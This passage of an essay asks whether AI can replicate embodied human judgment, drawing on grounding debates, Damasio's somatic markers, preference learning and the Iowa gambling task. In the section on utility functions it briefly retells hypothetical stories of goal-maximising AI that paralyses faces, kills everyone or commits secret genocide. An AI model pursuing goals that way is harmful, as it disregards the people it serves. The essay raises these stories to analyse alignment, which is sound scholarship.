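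Chalmers's standard case of thinking is judging, by which he means taking something to be true, such as that the sky is blue. Deciding how bad it is to get soaked is different because it draws on the very concepts he says a pure thinker would lack. So his argument shows that a machine without senses might think, but not that it could work out payoffs like Ana's in the umbrella example.

He also argues that lacking a concept need not mean giving worse answers. If Mary reasoned perfectly and knew every physical fact, it is not clear that leaving her room would enable her to answer any new question about red. He notes that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 got similar marks on standardised tests such as law school exams. In the debate slides *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) separates behaving as if one understands from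 experiencing as if one understands. He concludes that some kinds of understanding need sensory grounding, but good enough performance on cognitive tasks does not.

Both pieces of support are limited. No model has Mary's complete knowledge, so her case shows at most what is possible in principle. Law exams test little that depends on senses such as taste.

### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that Harnad's problem is real and argue that language models can solve it without senses. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding:

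- *Referential* grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, such as "football" to the feel of kicking.
- *Relational* grounding connects words to other words.
- *Communicative* grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects words to a store of facts.

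"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves the problem. Sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's own solution, links one representation to another inside the same system, so it doesn't explain how the sensory representation comes to be about anything. In the paper's thought experiment, a device records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do, and a network trains to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. That network would have full sensorimotor grounding, but like a language model, it would be learning from other people's interactions with the world and would have none of its own.

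On the theories of representation they draw on, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have preserved it because carrying that information was useful. The second condition explains how a representation, unlike smoke, can be wrong. For example, if brain cells evolved to detect edges, their firing is an error when no edge is there.

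They argue that text can satisfy the information condition secondhand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because a chain of testimony connects them to people who have. A language model adds one more link to that chain. For the other condition, they point mainly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. When human raters reward true answers, this training preserves internal states that help the model get the facts right. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the position on the board.

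If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things in the world. In a blog post about the paper, they observe that attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself give its words new referents. That depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for guiding successful action, which may be happening in newer robot models that learn from images, language and movement together. They do not claim that any of these systems understands language or has a mind.

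Harnad replied in *Vector Grounding?* that they were discussing something other than what he had meant. To him, a word is directly grounded only for a system that can recognise and handle the thing it refers to, which no chatbot can do. Much of this disagreement is about what to call "grounding". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a conference paper, objects on their own terms that further training directs a model's representations towards what people believe, as their text and ratings express it, and not towards the world. That would be a serious problem for a model of uranium, but much less of one for a model of what people find pleasant or worth paying for, because such a model mostly has to capture what people think and feel about an outcome.

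### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two camps. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent could have all four in a purely digital environment such as the internet, provided its actions there had consistent effects.

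They think only prediction, of the four, is possible without grounding, since language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test. Motivation and learning require an agent to rank some situations above others. A system that has information only about which symbols tend to follow which has no such ranking, so the ranking has to come from outside the system. They give the example of chatbots being trained on people's preferences between answers.

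The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has theorized that rationality depends on regulating a living body. One reply is that survival is just a long and difficult goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could require as much intelligence.

This may be right about intelligence in general, but their definitions leave out the hardest part of judgment. They classify affect, or feeling, as a human property and not a part of intelligence, and say that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. A chess program doesn't need to care about anything, but how good or bad an outcome is for a person depends in large part on how it feels. Someone could accept their whole argument and still deny that an agent without a body could tell how much a pair of wet shoes matters to Ana.

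Their account suggests a reply. If value can reach a machine through people's ratings, those ratings can reflect Ana's feelings even if the machine has none. The machine also only has to predict what Ana values, and prediction is the one ability they say requires no grounding.

Their arguments are less useful on tacit knowledge. They answer the objection that symbols are too coarse to capture physical experience by arguing that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if they are frequent enough. This is true of a recorded signal, but it does not help with a bodily state that nobody measured. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, though they do not think intelligence requires one.

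### From the meaning of "sour" to the ranking of lemons

Even if Harnad is right that a language model has no idea what "sour" means, the dictionary argument does not rule out the model predicting how people would judge lemons. Given the acid and sugar content of 20 lemons, together with tasters' notes on several hundred others, it might well rank the 20 by sourness in the same order as a panel of tasters. If it also had a lemonade seller's past purchases, it might estimate what each lemon was worth to her, which is judgment in the economists' sense.

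To show that missing meaning limits output, the argument must also assume that a system without the meaning or the taste of sourness will make mistakes that a person with a tongue would not. Bender and Koller made an assumption of this kind, and the catapult example counts against it. They also wrote that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, accurate translation might not require understanding. Ranking lemons accurately might not require it either.

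A cook can judge an unlabelled crate of lemons by biting into one. A model has no information about those particular lemons, but an acid meter could supply much of it. Defenders of the claim would have a better example if a model had the measurements and plenty of records of how people reacted to similar things, and still went wrong because it had never tasted anything. Such errors are most likely to turn up with flavours that few people have described and combinations that nobody has tried. Researchers can investigate whether models do worse than people in these cases by comparing models' ratings with those of human tasters.

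## The argument from felt value

The third version of the argument starts from a difference between models and people. Nothing a model did with a lemon could make it better or worse off, even if it ranked the 20 lemons perfectly, whereas a sailor with scurvy might die without one. Its defenders hold that things matter to people because people are living bodies that can come to harm, and that people find out what matters through feelings.

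### Survival as the source of value

To stay alive, the body must keep its temperature, blood chemistry, water and oxygen within narrow limits, a process called *homeostasis*. Some outcomes are therefore bad for Ana before she has formed any opinion about them. If rain chills her far enough, she will die. She senses how well her body is staying within these limits through feelings such as cold, hunger and pain. On this view, the 0 she gives to getting soaked starts as such a feeling, and she puts a number on it only later, if ever.

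A program that stores Ana's payoffs is different, because a programmer could swap the numbers so that a soaking scored 10 and a dry walk 0, and the program would run exactly as before while recommending wet clothes. Nobody could make that swap in Ana without altering her body. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, make a similar point about whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. Today's machines get their goals from designers, whereas a living thing has its own goal of staying alive. Man and Damasio think that advanced thinking grew out of the means of staying alive.

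This is a strong argument that present machines have no values of their own, but it is weaker against a machine that only has to predict Ana's values. A forecasting program with its numbers swapped would predict that she would leave the umbrella at home in a storm. It would be wrong the first time it rained, and training would then correct it, even though it had nothing at stake.

Damasio traces consciousness to the same source. In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he said that every patient he had studied with a complete loss of consciousness had damage to the brainstem, which receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. Large injuries to the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, impair consciousness but do not abolish it in the same way. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth also argues that consciousness is more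 likely to be a property of life than of computation. If they are right, a machine that is not alive probably has no experiences, but it might still make predictions and perform tasks.

Everything else that people value is harder to explain by the need to survive. People risk their lives for strangers and care about what happens after they die. According to the interviewer, Damasio's latest book treats religion, politics and markets as forms of homeostasis too. But when the interviewer asked how natural intelligence explained a particular politician, Damasio replied that people have different values and goals, and that he saw no need for biology to explain them. Even if the need to survive explains why anything matters to people at all, it does not explain why carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to Ana and 6 to Ben.

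### Somatic markers

Damasio based his theory of how feelings guide choices on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes people who were intelligent and successful before the damage. Afterwards they had trouble planning a working day or choosing suitable friends and partners, and their decisions led them to lose money, social standing and relationships. Their intelligence, language, memory and attention were normal, and in the laboratory they could still use their knowledge of social behaviour, but they expressed and felt much less emotion than their situations called for. Damasio reasoned that this loss of feeling contributed to the bad decisions.

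He then inferred what the damaged region does in healthy people. Suppose Ana leaves her umbrella at home and gets soaked. In response, her heart rate shifts, her glands release hormones and smooth muscle contracts, all changes that *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists. Her brain registers the pattern, which she feels as unpleasant. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores an association between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state. This association can bring the feeling back, but the region does not store the feeling itself or the facts of the situation.

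Weeks later, Ana sees a grey sky and pictures herself going out without the umbrella. The picture activates the association, and the unpleasant pattern returns and marks that option as bad. This returning signal is the somatic marker. Ana may notice it as alarm, or it may bias her choice without her noticing. A pleasant outcome can also leave a marker, which works as an incentive.

Damasio thought that markers support reasoning rather than replace it. They quickly rule out some options and favour others, which leaves few enough for a person to compare their benefits and drawbacks. Without markers, he argued, the options look almost equal, and a person has to reason through many combinations of option and outcome. He thought this explained why his patients often decided slowly and still made mistakes, and at other times chose impulsively.

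The theory offers a physical account of at least some tacit judgment. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* describes it as the scientific version of "gut feeling", embodied knowledge that people act on but cannot explain. The theory also gives the argument's second premise a mechanism, since Ana acquires her markers through what happens to her body.

But Damasio's theory is awkward to use against AI because it doesn't always require the body to react. He proposed that a marker can return in two ways. In the "body loop", the body changes and the brain senses the change. In the "as if" loop, the brain areas that represent the body take on the pattern directly, without a change in the body. Damasio believed that the body loop came first, in evolution and in individual development, but that people may now use the "as if" loop more often. If so, Ana needed her body to acquire the marker but may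 not need it each time she uses the marker. A stored signal that stands for "bad" can steer a choice, and a machine could have such a signal too. Damasio could answer that the signal means something only because it represents a living body. That may be true of the feeling, but the signal could steer a machine's choice without meaning anything to the machine.

*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) draws on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's view that the brain's core task is *allostasis*, or anticipating the body's needs. To do this, the brain relies on *interoception*, its sense of the body's internal state. People experience the results as *affect*, a simplified feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. Barrett holds that "no decision or action can be free of interoception and affect", including decisions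 that seem coldly rational.

In Damasio's theory, past experience attaches a marker to a kind of situation. If Barrett is right, the body's present state also affects every judgment. Ana may rate the umbrella differently on a morning when she is already cold and hungry, and the record of her past choices would not show why. This gives defenders of the fourth premise the hidden bodily state they need. But an influence on every decision can still be too small to change most of them, so experiments are needed to determine how much it matters.

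### Machines that could come to harm

Damasio does not rule out machines with feelings, and he and his colleague Kingson Man have proposed building robots that have an equivalent. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that robots don't need feelings as long as people keep them powered, connected and at a comfortable temperature. Man and Damasio would therefore build a robot from soft materials that can tear, and embed sensors in them to detect a cut in its "skin". A neural network would learn how events outside the robot affect its internal condition. They expect such a robot to find its own ways of staying intact, so that its basic goals and values would be "organically discovered" rather than set by a designer.

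This proposal weakens the claim from saying that AI can never replicate tacit judgment to saying that it cannot do so without something like vulnerability. On this view, AI lacks vulnerability now, but engineers might be able to supply it without using living tissue. Man and Damasio recognise that a robot bent on protecting itself could be dangerous. To address this, they propose giving it two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy, and tying its feelings to those of others. Science News called this a bit optimistic, and people who have both feelings and empathy do still harm one another.

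In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried out a minimal version in software. They had a small neural network identify handwritten digits that could also alter its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 could lower the rate, and the digits 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the network either "ingested" the digit it had just classified or rejected it. To decide, the program simulated the network at the old and new learning rates, and adopted the new one if it gave better accuracy on recent images.

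The experimenters made the task unstable by swapping the labels of two digits at random, so that an image of a 0 might count as a 9. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With a swap every 100 images, the fixed-rate network fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept learning.

The result gives little support to the idea that feelings improve judgment. A fixed learning rate is a weak baseline in a fast-changing task, and Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the rate automatically. In their published pseudocode, the rate also changes according to the digit the network predicts, so a misreading does not hurt the network as mistaking poison for food would hurt an animal. The network did not discover its own values, because the program measured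 success by labels that the experimenters supplied. The experiment ran as ordinary software, so any benefit did not depend on a body.

More recently, Damasio has stressed how far a robot would remain from a living thing. He told Nautilus that a vulnerable robot could develop consciousness, "but not like our consciousness". Someone can take an axe to a robot, he said, but it does not get hungry or thirsty, or grow up, age and die. Asked whether engineers could program decay into a robot, he agreed that they could, but added that nobody knows enough about robots. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) reach a similar position in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* by comparing AI with the human brain. They rule out replicating human consciousness at the present stage of AI, but accept that a machine could in principle have a very different kind.

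### Utility functions that leave out the body

Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester apply the argument to the utility functions that a society might write for a powerful AI system to maximise. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) begins with well-known stories about goals that go wrong. A machine with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's faces into permanent grins. A machine with the goal of making all people happy kills everyone, because then no unhappy people remain. Replacing happiness with a better measure of well-being rules out the grins, but a machine might still carry out a secret genocide until the few survivors, unaware of it, all flourish.

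In these stories, the utility function scores only the final state of the world, but people who hear them are horrified by what the machine does to reach it. Aliman and Kester call this mismatch the "perspectival fallacy". People write the function as detached observers, then condemn the result based on their own feelings.

Their second argument borrows a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a controller needs enough different responses to handle the range of problems it may face. Suppose two situations differ only in something that affects how people feel about them, and people approve of one but not the other. A utility function with no variable for that difference must give both the same score, so it misjudges at least one. An attacker who knows what the function leaves out can construct such cases.

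Aliman and Kester therefore want to replace the usual function U(s′), which depends only on the outcome s′, with one that depends on who is judging and in what condition:

value to Ana of an event = v(m(event, body, past, senses))

Here the event includes the starting state, the action and the outcome. "Body" stands for the signals from inside Ana's body, "past" for her earlier experience and "senses" for what she takes in from outside. The function m combines these into a mental state, and v converts that state into a number. Ben would have his own m and v. Agrawal and colleagues' payoff function covers the action and the state of the world but has no separate term for how Ana's body feels while she is judging.

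Nobody could rate every possible event this way, so Aliman and Kester suggest an approximation. A society would agree on a list of measurable factors, including emotional, cultural and legal ones. Each person would divide a fixed total of weight among the factors, and the society would add up everyone's weighted scores and revise the result at regular intervals, as with elections. Because people are bad at predicting how they will feel about future events, Aliman and Kester would also let people experience simulated futures in virtual reality. Researchers would measure how pleasant each person found the simulation from moment to moment and sum the results.

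A function with no data on a relevant bodily state may well make mistakes, but this shows that it needs information about bodies and feelings, not that the machine must have them. The body's signals are an input, and Aliman and Kester propose to measure the feelings those signals produce. They therefore reject the fourth premise, at least for whatever instruments and questionnaires can detect. Neither paper includes an experiment, so neither shows how large the mistakes would be. A machine also probably should not copy every effect of the body on moral judgment. If people condemn a stranger more harshly when they feel sick, a function that does the same would model them more accurately but give worse moral guidance.

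### Wisdom that comes from being vulnerable

Religious writers have argued that the body matters for moral wisdom as well as for choosing between options. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, describes a person as a union of body and soul whose spirit does not normally know anything without the body. Its examples of intelligence include tacit skills, such as an artisan's ability to see a form in raw material and a friend's ability to find the right word. In its account, people gain wisdom from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, whereas AI learns from data, some of which records human experience. The note concludes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The next paragraph says that no device working solely with data can ever measure up to such human experiences, although "currently" seems to leave room for change.

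Pope Leo XIV took up the theme in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, a form of papal teaching that the National Catholic Reporter describes as among the most authoritative. He writes that AI systems "do not possess a body, do not feel joy or pain" and do not know "from within" what love or responsibility means. He accepts that they often surpass people in speed and computing power and can simulate empathy, but he denies that they judge good and evil at all.

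Leo XIV bases this argument on how people become wise. They learn to care for others by doing it, for example by reading to a child or keeping an elderly person company. They discover compassion through their own limits, such as when they fall ill, lose someone they love or fail at something. A machine that cannot be hurt would never have these experiences, however many descriptions of them it processed.

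The psychologist M. J. Crockett reaches a similar view from Buddhism. *What AI Can't Know*, Crockett's December 2026 essay, discusses a chatbot ordained as a Zen priest and teachers who were having digital avatars made of themselves. Crockett grants that a Buddhist AI has some appeal, since it could quote any scripture at any hour and would have no bodily temptations. But Crockett argues that ethical wisdom is embodied and passes between people who are present to one another, so nobody can program compassion. The essay's main example of something a chatbot cannot share is a day spent lying in the grass with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax, shortly before Halifax had heart surgery that she might not have survived.

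Leo and Crockett describe convincingly how many people learn compassion, but someone who has not suffered a particular harm may still judge well about it. A cancer doctor who has never had cancer can learn from hundreds of patients how to give wise advice about whether another round of treatment is worth the misery. Leo could reply that the doctor has been ill in other ways and expects to die one day, so the patients' accounts mean something to her that they could not mean to a machine. That is plausible, but it does not show that the machine's advice would be worse.

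### Whether feelings improve judgment or define it

The idea that judgment needs feeling can mean two things. On the *causal* reading, feelings improve people's judgments, as somatic markers do in Damasio's theory. On the *constitutive* reading, feeling is part of what makes something a judgment, so an answer reached without feeling is not a judgment, however good it is.

Experiments can test the causal reading. Its proponents have to identify judgments that a system without feelings will get wrong, and if such a system does as well as people on those judgments, their argument fails. Showing that people rely on feelings is not enough, because a machine might reach equally good answers by another method. Proponents also have to show that nothing else can serve the same function as feelings.

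Even a machine whose output matched a human's could not refute the constitutive reading. The Vatican reasons this way when it objects that the Turing test is reductive because it assesses intelligence by responses, regardless of what produced them. But anyone who accepts this reading can no longer predict that machines will do worse. Suppose a program recommends biopsies for the same patients as the best doctors do. On the constitutive reading, the program has not judged anything, yet the patients fare just as well, so the reading gives no grounds for warning a hospital that its decisions will get worse.

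If a judgment must by definition include feeling, many human decisions also fail to qualify. Damasio thought people make a number of their daily choices without conscious feelings, because somatic markers operate outside awareness. Defenders of the argument could require only that a judgment come from a being able to feel, but then feeling need not play any part in the judgment itself.

The two readings are easy to confuse. Damasio's patients, whose choices went visibly wrong, are evidence only for the causal reading, and a machine's good choices count against that reading. Someone who cites the patients as proof that judgment needs feeling, and later dismisses a machine's good choices because the machine felt nothing, has switched readings.

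Holders of the constitutive reading can answer that people want more from a judgment than the right output. Leo XIV worries about automated decisions on jobs, credit and public services because the systems have no understanding of mercy or of the hope that people can change, and nobody may bear responsibility for the result. The Vatican defines a moral agent as someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. Apologies show why the right output may not be enough. A program might predict word for word what Ben would write to apologise to Ana, but if it sends the message without his knowledge, Ben has not apologised. A prisoner asking for parole may also want a hearing from someone who knows what it is like to lose years of life and will have to answer for the decision.

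This is a good reason to keep people in charge of some decisions even where machines are more accurate. But it concerns who ought to decide, not how well a machine can predict or perform. It also allows a person to rely on a machine's prediction and take responsibility for the outcome, and Leo himself asks for clear responsibility among those who design and use these systems. Having a stake is not always an advantage either, since courts bar judges who stand to gain from a case. Defenders can reply that they mean the vulnerability all people share, not a private interest. That reply suits a parole hearing better than advice about an umbrella, which affects only Ana.

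## The case that judgment can be learned from its traces

Opponents of the claim can accept nearly everything its defenders say about people. Ana may have needed a body to learn what a soaking is like, and she may need feelings to choose well. But once she judges something, she acts on her judgment, talks about it or rates the thing she judged, and other people can use that evidence. On this view, a machine can learn from the evidence without repeating the bodily process behind the judgment, much as a tailor can take a customer's measurements from a jacket that already fits.

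Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued in *Prediction Machines* (2018) that judgment should be left to people because "only humans can express the relative rewards from taking different actions". An opponent can reply that a machine can record whatever people express and learn from it. Since about 2000, computer scientists have been developing methods, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, that infer people's goals from their actions.

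### Inferring a payoff from choices

Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices *revealed preferences*. Suppose an observer who has no idea how rain feels notes the forecast each morning and whether Ana takes her umbrella. Ana leaves it behind when the chance of rain is below 20% and carries it when the chance is higher, so at exactly 20% the two options must be worth the same to her. If leaving the umbrella is worth 10 to her when it stays dry and 0 when it rains, then leaving it at a 20% chance of rain is worth 10 × (1 − 0.2) + 0 × 0.2 = 8, so carrying it must also be worth 8.

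The observer had to assume the ends of the scale, 0 for a soaking and 10 for a dry walk with free hands. If they were 0 and 100, carrying would score 80 and Ana would behave the same way. Her choices also don't show whether she minds a soaking more than Ben does, because the observer set a soaking to 0 for both of them.

Real choices are also noisy, since people forget umbrellas or leave in a hurry. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual way for AI researchers to allow for this, which is to assume that people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If the chance of rain is p, this gives

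probability that Ana carries the umbrella = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(10p − 2)))

With β = 1, she carries it on 27% of mornings when the chance of rain is 10%, on 50% when it is 20% and on 73% when it is 30%. The observer therefore looks for the forecast at which she carries it half the time. If the observer already knows β, about 16 mornings with forecasts near 20% are enough to estimate the value of carrying it with a standard error of about half a point.

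Systematic mistakes cause more trouble than random ones. People often misjudge low and high probabilities. If Ana treats a 20% chance of rain as though it were 30%, carrying is really worth 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 to her, although her behaviour is the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more extreme result by Armstrong and Mindermann. Applied to Ana, it means that her choices fit equally well with the theory that she wants to be soaked and always picks the option she likes less. Neither more observations nor a preference for simpler theories can rule this out, so the observer has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

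This matters less for predicting Ana's choices than for learning her payoffs, because all of these theories predict the same behaviour on an ordinary morning. It matters a great deal if the machine is to advise her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one number can represent everything people value. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values that they sometimes cannot trade off against one another. They also argue that learning a single reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to make those trade-offs. Such tasks include deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but perhaps not whether to have children.

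Finding the 8 is a success at prediction only, since the method works whether or not the observer can feel anything.

### What language records

A human observer would rule out the theory that Ana wants to get soaked partly because they dislike it themselves, while a machine could rule it out because people have so often written that they dislike getting soaked.

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (2026), Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten argue that language records a great deal of human experience. They describe vocabularies as compression schemes for the human *umwelt*, the world as humans perceive it. Number words, one of their examples, are easy to learn, but hardly anyone could invent them. People without them struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among others who count. Anyone who learns a language acquires thousands of distinctions that earlier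 speakers worked out.

They think this explains why training a network to predict the next word can teach it so much. Learning that "morning" often follows "good" takes only simple statistics. But a network that has learned something about what matters to diners can more easily predict how a restaurant review will end after a complaint about cold soup. Lupyan and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn perceptual relationships, as well as causal links that researchers had thought nobody could learn from passive observation. If so, Fjelland was wrong to think that a system has to act in the world to learn about causes.

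People, too, seem to learn about other minds partly through words, even though they have bodies and senses. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with tasks that require working out what someone else thinks, but adults who lose language after a stroke have no marked difficulty with them. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language matters most while this ability is developing, since people mainly find out what others are thinking by being told.

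Their article is a short argument about intelligence in general and does not test whether models learn what things are worth. It also notes that language models see orders of magnitude more text than any person does, which may mean that a body or inborn abilities let people learn from far less. A compressed record can also lose detail, since the one word "sour" describes lemons, vinegar and old milk.

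### Whether models of text and images converge

Researchers can investigate how much detail survives by comparing models trained on text with models trained on images. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" even when they learn from different kinds of data. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on enough text could learn much of what a model trained on images learns.

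The reasoning begins with the fact that a photograph and its caption are both traces of the same event. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with

similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

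Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, these probabilities are the same for photographs as for captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision and language models using images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, it found the images that a vision model placed closest to the image and the captions that a language model placed closest to the caption, then measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. The paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. In a smaller study of colour, it reproduced a finding that models trained on text arrange colours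 much as people perceive them.

Later tests suggest that much of the gap is real. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original comparison used only 1,024 pairs, so two models could pick the same neighbour because nothing better was available. When the comparison set was enlarged to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that had learned from the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets. Agreement held steady only when the number of neighbours considered grew in proportion to the set, and longer captions improved it only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. With more cars to choose from, for example, a vision model may find one in the same pose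 while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can also score higher by chance. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which caption went with which image. After they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that the ten nearest neighbours among about 1,000 items are still a coarse measure.

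Other results are more favourable. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reported translating between the internal representations of different text models without any matched examples. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, did the same between images and text. Their program grouped the images and the captions separately, matched the groups by their relative positions, and then rotated one set onto the other. The right caption would rank about 1,540th out of 10,000 on average, compared with about 5,000th under random matching and about sixth with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million matched pairs. Text and images therefore share enough structure for a program to match them roughly, but not precisely, without matched examples.

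Ordinary language models may also extract less from text than it contains. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved that, under idealised conditions, separate networks learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if each trains on pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions or two photographs. Next-word prediction instead pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, so the network also learns the writer's habits of wording, which have no counterpart in an image. A text network with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on descriptions of web images, scored 0.184 on the original kind of test, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154.

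These results make it likely that a model trained on text will group lemons with limes rather than with bread, but they give much less reason to expect it to arrange 20 lemons as a vision model would. The case for learning judgment from its traces does not depend on full convergence, though, because a model could give the same ratings as people while organising its information differently. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behaved alike despite such differences.

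The proofs also assume that the observations include everything important. Balestriero and LeCun note that a caption describes only part of a photograph, and Huh and colleagues accept that models cannot fully converge if their inputs contain different information. A photograph of Ana at lunch may not show how hungry she is or whether her back hurts.

### What a hidden bodily state does to accuracy

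Suppose a meal is worth 10 to Ana when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, and she is equally likely to be either. A model without data on her hunger has to make the same prediction in both cases. The prediction that minimises the mean squared error is the average, 7. It is always wrong by 3, so the mean squared error is 9. Training the model on a million more meals without data on her hunger would not reduce this error.

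Now give the model a signal of hunger, perhaps based on the time since she last ate, that is right 90% of the time in both states. When the signal indicates hunger, the best guess is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. When it indicates that she is full, the best guess is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. The guess is wrong by 0.6 nine times out of ten and by 5.4 the rest of the time, so the mean squared error is

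0.9 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 5.4² = 3.24

A signal that was right 99% of the time would reduce this to about 0.36. The error also depends on how much hunger changes the value of the meal. If hunger only raised it from 6.8 to 7.2, a model with no signal would have a mean squared error of 0.04. A model that ignores an influence on every decision, such as the one Barrett describes, may therefore still have very little error.

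The machine in this example is limited by a missing input. Better sensors or asking Ana whether she is hungry could reduce that limit. Giving the machine its own stomach would not help, because its hunger would carry no information about hers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing inputs "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that a model trained on numerical ratings to minimise squared error will settle on the average, as in the guess of 7. Developers often train chatbots on comparisons between two answers instead. The model then ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others, a rule known as the *Borda count*, which can give a different result.

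Suppose Ana is hungry 40% of the time and can choose between the meal and a coffee. The coffee is always worth 5 to her, while the meal is worth 10 when she is hungry and 4 when she isn't, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. The meal is worth more on average, but she prefers the coffee 60% of the time, so a model that learns only from her comparisons will rank the coffee higher. The comparisons record which option she preferred, but not by how much.

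Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that models estimate a range of possible values instead of a single number. A model of Ana's meals could then show that the value is usually near either 4 or 10, which would alert its users that something was missing. They tried this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and did not tell the model which aim each rater had judged. The method detected that the two aims sometimes conflicted.

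### When there are few traces or none

Ana decides whether to carry an umbrella hundreds of times a year, but she may decide only once whether to have a biopsy. To predict that decision, a model has to rely on what she has said, what she has chosen in other situations and what similar people have done. If the data include few people like her, the model may have very little evidence to use.

A new situation can also reveal a mistake that did not show in earlier data. Ana's 20% threshold may mean that carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to her and she reads forecasts correctly, or that it is worth 7 and she treats 20% as 30%. If a new weather app corrected any misreading, she would keep her threshold in the first case but move it to 30% in the second. Her past mornings fit both explanations, so they cannot be used to predict which she would do.

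A friend with a body like Ana's may have an advantage over a machine. If Ana moves to a city with freezing rain, the friend can step outside there without a coat and get some idea of how much worse it would be to get soaked. A machine without such a body has to rely on other people's measurements or descriptions. Plenty of people have written about freezing rain, so the friend's advantage may be small in this case.

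## Do people need bodily signals and every sense to judge well?

The friend who steps out into the freezing rain is using a body to judge. People often do this, but the argument's second premise is that they need to. Researchers can test that premise by studying people who have lost a bodily signal or never had it. If these people still judge well, the signal is not strictly necessary, but if they judge badly, people probably rely on it.

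### The Iowa gambling task

Much of the experimental evidence for somatic markers, the learned bodily feelings in Damasio's theory, comes from a card game that his group at the University of Iowa designed in the 1990s. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the game and review the results. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also lose money. The player doesn't know the pattern of losses or when the game will end.

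| Deck | Win per card | Losing cards in every ten | Total losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

To do well, a player has to give up the larger wins of decks A and B. The designers thought the pattern was too complicated to work out, so players would have to rely on feeling.

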